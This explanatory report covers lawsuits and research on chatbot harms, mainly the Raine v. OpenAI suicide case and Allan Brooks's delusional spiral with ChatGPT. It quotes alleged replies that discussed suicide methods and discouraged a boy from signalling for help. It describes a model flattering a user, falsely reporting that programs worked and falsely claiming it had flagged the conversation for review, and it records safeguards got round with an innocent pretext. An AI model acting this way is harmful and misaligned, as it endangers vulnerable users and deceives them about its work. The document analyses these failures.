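Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January, the day after the settlement filing. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first case of its kind brought by a state. The state alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as safe for children while exposing them to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. It also alleges that the company collected children's data without their parents' consent, and that some characters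 were modelled on figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), Kentucky alleges that a girl mentioned an intention to kill herself more than 50 times, and that Character.AI neither told her parents nor tried to connect her with professional help. A running count of such messages would have been enough to recognise the pattern without any subtle judgment about attachment, but somebody would also have had to be required to act on it.

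A less redacted version of Kentucky's complaint became public in October 2026. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that it describes disturbing conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children. If the allegations are accurate, the measures of late 2024 did not stop the problem. Oberoi noted that the company had since added further safeguards, and that she could not reproduce the behaviour. A reporter's brief test is reasonable evidence about whether a character will still produce an openly cruel message, but it provides little evidence about what happens to a lonely user over several months.

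Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction, Character.AI's profits from the alleged conduct, and civil penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) puts the penalties at $2,000 for each wilful violation. The case was in a Kentucky state court, and as of 7 December 2026 Bot Mutiny knew of no ruling on the allegations.

By then the company was in bankruptcy. It filed on 12 October 2026 and blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million and high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. The service kept running while the company looked for buyers. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to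 its technology and other intellectual property. The company scheduled an auction for 1 December and a court hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

On 14 October, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Kentucky's, told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They were also concerned about users' data, including private conversations that a buyer might acquire.

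## Adam Raine's months of conversation with ChatGPT

Unlike Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine talked to a general assistant rather than a fictional character, and he began with homework. The record of his conversations is also fuller. His parents found them on his devices after his death, and their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), quotes dozens of messages, most of them dated. The parents' lawyers chose which messages to quote, and no trial has tested the complaint's account.

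### From geometry to April 2025

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemical symbols and Spanish verbs, and in October he asked about California's rules for teenage drivers. He also asked about universities and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine.

In late autumn, Adam wrote to ChatGPT that he felt lonely, bored and anxious, and felt nothing about the recent deaths of his grandmother and his dog. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. The Raines criticize ChatGPT for not suggesting professional help. Taken alone, though, its reply resembles what many kind people might have said. When Adam called life meaningless, ChatGPT named the philosophies that fitted his view and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family.

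In December, Adam told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. It replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". According to the complaint, ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with him by January.

By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. On 10 March he asked whether it would consider him suicidal. It said he was describing suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". He then told it about suicide attempts on 22, 24 and 27 March, and said nobody else knew about them. The complaint lists a fourth attempt on 4 April.

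Some of the replies the Raines object to most date from these weeks. On 24 March, Adam wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury but she hadn't said anything. ChatGPT answered, "You're not invisible to me." On 27 March, after he described a difficult talk with her, ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain for now. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave the sign and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

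The Raines allege that in April ChatGPT discussed Adam's plans with him approvingly and offered to help him write a letter to his parents. He died on 11 April, a few hours after a last conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly answered practical questions about his preparations.

Published accounts disagree about some of these dates. Fortune (2025) put Adam's first questions about methods in December, not January. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (Silberling, 2025) reports that OpenAI counts roughly nine months of use, whereas the complaint covers about seven. Both could be right if he used ChatGPT occasionally over the summer. The complaint's introduction dates the offer of a letter to five days before his death, but its detailed account dates it to the early hours of 10 April.

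### The versions he was talking to

The complaint attributes all these conversations to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several updates to that model while Adam was using it.

| GPT-4o update | Replaced on | What the complaint dates to that period |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2024 | 20 November 2024 | Schoolwork, driving rules, university plans |
| 20 November 2024 | 29 January 2025 | Adam says the thought of suicide calms him; discussion of methods begins |
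| 29 January 2025 | 27 March 2025 | Use reaches 3.7 hours a day; he reports attempts on 22 and 24 March |
| 27 March 2025 (GG) | 25 April 2025 | He reports an attempt on 27 March and another on 4 April; he dies on 11 April |

The complaint dates his first messages about loneliness only to "late fall", so they could be from either of the first two periods. It is also unclear which version answered him on 27 March, the day GG came out.

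No single update explains the case. HH, the version that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users, came out two weeks after Adam's death. GG may have made his last two weeks worse, but by then he had already reported two suicide attempts. Earlier updates were meant to improve ChatGPT's memory for key parts of a conversation, make its writing more natural and, in January, make it "a bit more enthusiastic" with emoji. Such changes might make a chatbot more appealing to confide in, but their release notes don't mention conversations about suicide. If the fault was already present in the autumn, OpenAI could not have removed it by rolling back one version in March.

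In October 2025 the Raines proposed a different turning point in an amended version of *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, where they blame two changes to OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. Guidelines from 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced this with an instruction to give users who discuss suicide a space to "feel heard and understood", and never to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025 it allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations". According to the amended complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and messages with self-harm language increased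 tenfold.

The first change came before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly and could have affected every conversation he had. But according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive, empathic language. If so, the supportive style was more than a year old by May 2024. The amended complaint also describes a later Model Spec as requiring ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, which weakens its claim that OpenAI had abandoned refusal.

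Counsellors stay in conversations about self-harm without encouraging it, though the Raines call it an "unresolvable contradiction" to tell a chatbot to do the same. A chatbot can keep talking to a person in distress while refusing to discuss methods. Refusing to discuss self-harm at all may turn away someone who has just confided in the chatbot for the first time.

The February change is a weaker explanation. The troubling conversations began in December, and a teenager whose condition is getting worse may use a chatbot more regardless of its rules. The release notes list no GPT-4o update between 29 January and 27 March. So the new wording would have affected Adam's conversations in those weeks only if OpenAI had already trained the model to follow it, or changed the model without announcing it.

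### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chat history showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told the chatbot about significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it.

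MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that the 100 directions were to crisis services and people he trusted. According to OpenAI, he also told ChatGPT in his last days and weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. Silberling reported that OpenAI also argued Adam had got round ChatGPT's safety features.

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, that the original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It gave the transcripts to the court under seal and said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. In December, OpenAI added that the Raines had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision about the rest.

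The complaint supports part of this defence. It quotes Adam telling ChatGPT the day before he died that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. It also describes several times when ChatGPT suggested that he get help, including after messages saying he intended to die that night.

### Whether ChatGPT responded badly

The two sides' figures on how often ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help are compatible. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Briefly's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* quotes a news report saying that, according to the lawsuit, only 20 percent of these mentions came with a referral to the 988 crisis line. That would be about 255 referrals, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of more than 100. So both sides can accept that ChatGPT often pointed Adam towards help, and the dispute is about what else it wrote.

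If the quotations are accurate, some of those other replies were plainly bad, even by OpenAI's own standards. The company had trained its models not to provide self-harm instructions, yet the complaint quotes replies that discuss methods in detail. In its November statement, OpenAI said the quoted chats needed more context, but it did not say they were false. Context could change how a reader sees the milder replies, such as the one about an escape hatch, but it is hard to think of any that would justify a chatbot asking a suicidal sixteen-year-old not to leave a sign that might lead someone to stop him.

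The complaint gives some support to the argument that Adam got around the safety features. In one exchange from March, ChatGPT first resisted his question and gave him crisis resources, then answered after he offered an innocent reason for asking. But the complaint also says that ChatGPT itself had suggested that kind of reason to him. And a safeguard for people in crisis has to account for the many who will hide why they are asking.

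### Whether the replies caused his death

ChatGPT's bad replies do not prove that it caused Adam's death. He had lived with suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and many people with such thoughts never talk to a chatbot. Adam's growing use of ChatGPT is ambiguous evidence, as in Sewell Setzer's case.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. Under the law they rely on, it need not have been the only cause. Long-standing risk factors therefore don't decide the case in OpenAI's favour, since a product can do the most damage to people who were already vulnerable, but they make it harder to work out what would have happened without ChatGPT.

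The Raines' claims about what ChatGPT did to Adam vary in strength. The broadest, that it displaced his family over several months, is hard to separate from the withdrawal that often comes with depression. The complaint also makes the narrower allegation that it gave him information he used. The claim about the exchange of 27 March is narrower still, and perhaps the most telling. Adam said he wanted someone to find out and stop him, and the reply discouraged the one step he had proposed that might have led to this. Nobody can know whether he would have taken that step, or whether it would have saved him. OpenAI's statement that he had already reached out to people also suggests that he did not depend on ChatGPT's approval to look for help.

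### What OpenAI's systems flagged

OpenAI runs moderation software that estimates how likely it is that a message or image belongs to a category such as self-harm or violence. The complaint gives these counts for Adam's conversations:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times.
- The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.
- It gave 181 of the flagged messages a score above 50 percent, and 23 a score above 90 percent.
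- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

The complaint presents all this as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but it doesn't explain how the family's lawyers obtained the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run the messages through it afterwards. In that case the counts would show what the company's technology could detect, but not what it recorded while Adam was alive.

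The weekly figures are also hard to reconcile with the total. A steady rise from about three flagged messages a week to 20, over the 19 weeks from the start of December, would add up to only a little over 200. Unless many of the messages were flagged earlier, some weeks must have had far more than 20.

According to the complaint, OpenAI never responded to a flag by stopping a conversation, notifying Adam's parents or requiring that he be put in touch with a person. The Raines contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics or the text of a book. The comparison shows that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse a request reliably, but ending the conversation might still have been unsafe for a boy who called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

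OpenAI's August 2025 description of its safeguards helps explain why flags led to so little action. Software checked ChatGPT's replies and was supposed to block those that went against its safety training. If a user seemed to be planning to harm other people, OpenAI sent the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent, involve the police. OpenAI described no such review for users who might harm themselves, and said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

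Privacy is a serious reason not to send police to a teenager's home, but a weaker reason not to have a trained person read the messages, since OpenAI already did this for threats to others. If the complaint's counts are right, a rule that sent a user's messages for review after ten flags in one week would have identified Adam by April at the latest. It would also have identified other users, but the counts don't show how many.

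According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations, and the moderation software gave it a self-harm score of zero. Months of earlier messages would have made the photograph's meaning clear, but the score apparently did not take them into account. The Raines say that OpenAI's technology could also look for patterns across whole conversations, and that this analysis "would have revealed textbook warning signs". Their wording implies that OpenAI had not run this analysis on Adam's chats.

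ChatGPT had more of this context. It had stored Adam's age in its memory, according to the complaint, and one of its last replies referred to a later date he had named for his death. This undercuts the Raines' allegation that OpenAI programmed the model to ignore accumulated evidence and assume innocent intent each time. The model evidently used what Adam had told it but still gave a harmful answer.

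### The admission about long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. It did not name Adam, but referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might respond properly to a user's first mention of suicide by suggesting a crisis line, yet much later in a long exchange give the same user an answer that its safeguards were meant to prevent.

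The word "degrade" can mislead, because a model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation and only the text it works from changes. The model produces each reply by continuing everything written so far, and after hundreds of messages most of that text is the conversation itself. If the chat has settled into an intimate, affirming tone, another reply in that tone becomes more likely and a sudden refusal less likely. Training on short exchanges gives the model little practice at breaking such a pattern. This account is plausible, but OpenAI did not describe the mechanism.

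OpenAI also admitted that it had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier, which scores messages, had underestimated how serious the content was. It was adjusting the scores that trigger its protections, and was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. For a user who returns every day for months, this gap may matter as much as the length of any one conversation.

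OpenAI's admission only partly fits the Raines' account. As it would predict, some of the replies they quote came after Adam had been using the chatbot for a long time. But in the exchange where ChatGPT first resisted, it gave way after just one more message from him. Long conversations may have weakened the safeguards, but some seem to have been easy to get past anyway.

OpenAI's own test results also suggest that its ordinary testing had missed the problem. The amended complaint cites the system card for GPT-5, a document of safety results that OpenAI published on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The second test may also have had harder questions, so length may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the perfect score on single questions revealed little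 about how the model would behave in conversations like Adam's.

The Raines also blame a rushed launch. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a Google event, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. That may have been reckless, but several more months of single-question tests would probably not have exposed this fault.

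It is still unclear when OpenAI learned of the weakness. The company wrote only that "we have learned over time". The amended complaint argues that OpenAI either found the weakness in testing and released GPT-4o anyway, or found it later and kept selling the product without telling users. The admission shows that OpenAI knew by August 2025, but it does not establish that the company knew in April, when Adam was still alive. OpenAI could have tested long conversations much earlier, since it had conversations of every length on its own computers.

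### The case up to December 2026

The Raines are suing over defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. They want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to protect minors and other vulnerable users. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the amended complaint changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. That change makes the evidence about what OpenAI knew, and when, more important.

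Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case* described a request by OpenAI for documents from Adam's memorial service and the names of those who attended. OpenAI later said it seeks only information relevant to the case.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced that a court had coordinated several such cases in California into one proceeding. By 1 December 2026 the proceeding covered 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The Raines' case had no verdict more than fifteen months after they sued.

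## Delusions that grew over weeks of conversation

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi on 6 May 2025, a week after OpenAI finished withdrawing its flattering update, HH. By the end of May, he had warned the US National Security Agency that he could break modern encryption and was checking through his curtains for a black van. Like Adam Raine, he was using a general-purpose assistant and had started with a harmless question. But Brooks was 47 and had no history of mental illness, and he later gave reporters his entire chat history.

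### Allan Brooks, 6 to 24 May 2025

DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints the New York Times report on Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The Times put the total time at 300 hours over 21 days. That would be more than 14 hours a day, so the total may include time when a conversation was open but idle.

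Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years, for recipes, emails and advice during his divorce. On 6 May he remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought this was where ChatGPT's replies went from mostly accurate to flattering. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, counted only 36 messages between Brooks's first question about pi and a reply telling him that he had "pierced the veil". Around midnight he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he said he hadn't finished high school, it mentioned Leonardo da Vinci.

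Brooks's idea was that numbers might change over time and acquire new properties. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and suggested uses for it, including cryptography on 8 May. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote computer programs for him to run. According to the Times, it falsely reported success when the programs made little progress. Brooks had no training in computer science and could not tell that the reports were false. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the work for the newspaper and found that it mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser ones. He said that a language model asked to verify something will often "just cheat".

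On 13 May Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop. ChatGPT told him that he was not hallucinating and had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf, reproduces the reply. Two days later he wrote to the National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, using documents that ChatGPT had drafted. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT said the silence showed how serious his findings were, and on 17 May it told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

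On 19 May Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic. "This isn't delusion. This is discovery," ChatGPT replied, adding that his brother had not seen what Brooks had seen. By then Brooks was skipping meals and smoking more cannabis, and his work was suffering. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

Brooks stopped believing in his theory after his second attempt at checking it with Google's chatbot, Gemini. The first time, he described the theory in leading terms, and Gemini answered that if it were viable he would have a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini rated the chance that such a discovery was real as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT replied that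 the whole thing was invented.

The Times reporters thought Gemini had rejected Brooks's story because it was starting fresh. To test this, they gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the middle of his conversation and asked for only the next reply each time. Both models encouraged him much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from. The test was small, but it suggests a limit to rollbacks, which change the model and leave the conversation as it was. If even a competitor's model continues the story it is given, a user deep in a delusion may notice little difference after a rollback.

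### What OpenAI could have noticed

When Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself, it told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether something had changed, and OpenAI confirmed that nothing had.

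Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the harm and quoting the conversation. Adler found the replies largely generic, including one that offered advice on personalisation settings. A support agent eventually wrote that the case showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Iterative deployment relies on somebody noticing a fault. Brooks had noticed this one, understood it and reported it in detail, but according to Adler his report never reached the Trust and Safety team.

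Adler then ran OpenAI's own classifiers on one conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that they rated 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 percent as flattering Brooks for being unique. Adler concluded that OpenAI could have detected the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". He may be right about that, but it is less clear how useful an alarm would have been. ChatGPT agreed with a great many people that spring, and without the same percentages for ordinary conversations, nobody can say how many of those the alarm would also have flagged.

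Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic, and that the "purported rollback" had not prevented what happened to him. He says in his complaint that the model was GPT-4o, so he was presumably talking to GG, the version OpenAI had just restored. He also blames a memory feature that OpenAI had expanded in April. Toner thought such a feature might make matters worse, because a new chat that draws on old ones is not really new. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, partly by encouraging breaks during long sessions. As of March 2026, OpenAI had not filed a defence.

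### Delusion and "AI psychosis"

The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a wider condition, in which delusions occur alongside hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, or difficulty functioning.

Brooks is hard to classify under these definitions. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript for the Times, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither had met him in May. For several days Brooks explained away the experts' silence and his brother's doubts, as a deluded person would. But he also kept looking for evidence against his theory, and abandoned the theory the same day he found some.

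Many researchers and clinicians are wary of the popular term "AI psychosis". Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis. A 2026 literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of symptoms that appear or worsen around the time of chatbot use, not as an established diagnosis. The case evidence cannot show that the chatbot caused the symptoms. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, published in April 2026, clinicians attribute the term "AI psychosis" to the media and describe a minority of users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point.

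The term "delusional spiral" avoids some of this trouble because it describes the conversation. In such a spiral, the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs, whether or not the user has a mental illness.

### Nineteen users' chat logs

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, studied what such conversations contain. They collected logs from 19 people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, or from those people's families. Some answered a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group where Brooks now works. The group had more than 200 members by January 2026. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o and about 12 percent were with GPT-5, though the team could not identify the model for nine participants.

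The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples and drew up 53 codes for things a message might do, such as express isolation or claim that the chatbot has feelings. They later cut the list to 28. Because there were too many messages to read, they had one of Google's Gemini models score each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match, but the threshold was 9 for codes about self-harm and violence and for a few others.

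To check the results, the team drew 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had marked as matches and ten at random. Three people labelled each message without seeing Gemini's answer, and Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.57 against the human majority. That is close to the 0.61 the humans scored among themselves, on judgments that people often dispute. Agreement varied widely between codes. It was only 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so that code's rates are unreliable.

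These were the main results:

- Chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of their messages. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is more than 80 percent.)
- In 37.5 percent of their messages, chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.
- In 21.2 percent, they claimed or implied that they were sentient.
- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their own messages.
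- After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. Conversations also ran longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

Love and sentience tended to come up together. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

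Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. After violent messages, they encouraged the user in about a third of cases. The counts are small and come from a few people. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

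These rates describe people who had already come to harm. Participants volunteered, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are. It also had no comparison group. Several of its codes for sycophancy cover ordinary courtesies, such as summarising what the user has just written, and a chatbot may do that just as often when helping somebody plan a holiday. The claims of sentience are stronger evidence that these conversations were unusual, since few people planning a holiday would see such claims in a fifth of the replies.

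The link with longer conversations could also run in either direction. A declaration of love may keep somebody talking, but a person who is already absorbed will talk for longer and draw more of them. Moore and colleagues leave open whether these topics cause heavy use or result from it.

### How a conversation keeps a delusion going

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy, the usual explanation for delusional spirals, on the chat logs of 19 people and found that another process mattered more. In the sycophancy explanation, the user proposes something false, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain.

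They first had a language model label each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. About 15 percent of the users' messages and about 29 percent of the chatbots' did. They then built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely. The statistical model includes four influences, because the user and the chatbot can each affect the other's later messages and their own. Each message's influence fades, and its half-life is the number of turns it takes to halve.

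For a chatbot's next message, the model for an average participant comes to this:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = −2.57 + 5.68 × *U* + 1.25 × *C*

*U* is the remaining influence of the user's earlier delusional messages, and *C* is the remaining influence of the chatbot's. If both are zero, the formula gives a chance of about 7 percent. If the chatbot's earlier messages add 2 to the log-odds (another way to express a probability), the chance rises to about 36 percent. They added at least that much for a quarter of all the chatbot messages in the logs.

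| Influence | Strength of one message | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user affects the chatbot strongly, but three-quarters of the effect fades after about one turn. The effect of the chatbot's own message on its later replies takes about five turns to fade as much. If the chatbot endorses the delusion again within those five turns, the new effect adds to what remains of the old one. Over a long conversation, the chatbot's influence on itself therefore became the largest of the four influences. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion turning after the user has given it a push.

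This helps explain why Brooks's reality checks failed. After a few days, ChatGPT had written most of the text it was continuing. A model that has already written dozens of messages about a revolutionary discovery tends to give answers consistent with them, so Brooks was unlikely to get the second opinion he thought he was asking for. Toner compared chatbots to improvising actors, and said it would have been "pretty lame" for ChatGPT to tell him to take a break and get some sleep at that point in the story.

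The finding doesn't rule out flattery as a cause, because the model tracks whether a message endorses a delusion but doesn't separate flattering endorsements from sober ones. When ChatGPT stayed consistent with its earlier messages to Brooks, it was mostly being consistent with praise. A less sycophantic chatbot might never have written the first few messages that the later ones followed. Once those messages existed, though, reducing the chatbot's tendency to agree with the user would have removed only part of the pressure to keep endorsing the delusion.

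Mehta and colleagues also compared their full model with one in which chatbots echo users without influencing them. The full model fitted the logs far better, so a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for what the user had already written. Economists call this Granger causality. It does not prove causation, because something outside the log, such as a sleepless night, could affect both the chatbot's messages and the user's. The researchers could not settle the question with an experiment, because it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

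The labels may also make influence seem to last longer than it did. The language model that assigned them saw each message together with the three before it, so a run of delusional messages could have affected how it labelled the next one. This might lengthen the estimated half-lives somewhat, but it would not obviously explain why the chatbot's influence on itself added up to so much more than the user's.

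### An experiment with simulated users

Researchers can experiment freely when a language model plays the user instead of a real person, as in *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026). The team took Reddit posts from 2019 and selected 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about paranoia, hallucinations, feelings of unreality and similar experiences. The team matched them with others who wrote about subjects such as engineering, physics and cooking and never posted in the mental health forums. A small version of GPT-5 read five posts by each person, then imitated that person for 34 turns of conversation with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models, Llama and Qwen.

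A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled posts from the first group of forums. For the simulated users from that group, the score averaged about 0.74 and rose as the conversation went on, with all three chatbots. For the other simulated users, it averaged about 0.37 and stayed level or fell. The score rose fastest in conversations about whether reality was fake or simulated. Chatbots often answered such doubts by saying that some philosophers take the idea seriously.

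In a further run, the researchers gave the chatbot the current score before each reply. It became more cautious and the scores fell. The simulated users were the same and only the chatbot's replies had changed, so the upward drift in scores came at least partly from what the chatbot wrote, not just from the model playing the user.

Real people may respond quite differently from a language model imitating a frightened person. The model doesn't lose sleep or have a stake in being right, and is presumably much easier to persuade. The classifier was also trained on the forums people posted in, so its scores may partly reflect the topics they often discussed as well as their delusions. Shimgekar and colleagues describe the conversations as stress tests and make no clinical claims.

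The comparison group's scores stayed flat, but they are averages, and a harm that affected one physics enthusiast in ten thousand would not noticeably change them. Chatbots may therefore also endanger people who don't already have unusual beliefs. Brooks had asked about mathematics, and ChatGPT was praising him as a visionary after about as many messages as these simulations contained.

### Cause or coincidence

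*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2026 review, notes that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for over a century. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Radio and television supplied the content of many delusions without necessarily causing them. Someone who is becoming psychotic in 2025 may well talk to a chatbot all night, but might have become just as ill without it.

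Some published cases support this objection. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and started him on medication when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot cannot have started his illness, though it may have made treatment harder. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin regarded drugs as the main cause and the chatbot as one of several other factors.

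In other cases, the chatbot use began before the symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of confusion, bizarre behaviour and total insomnia. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. On her phone, her parents found thousands of chatbot messages, starting three months earlier, in which the bot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The order of events and the match between the replies and her delusions suggest that the chatbot played a role. But she also had a fever and a racing heart, and her doctors investigated physical causes at length.

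For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, researchers searched 578,058 records from 215,712 psychiatric patients and found 73 with relevant mentions of AI. They classed 28 of these as AI psychosis, where chatbot use seems to have contributed to the illness, and another 28 as having psychotic ideas in which AI was just the subject. The remaining 17 had used AI neutrally. A separate review of psychiatrists' notes, which Moore and colleagues cite, found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

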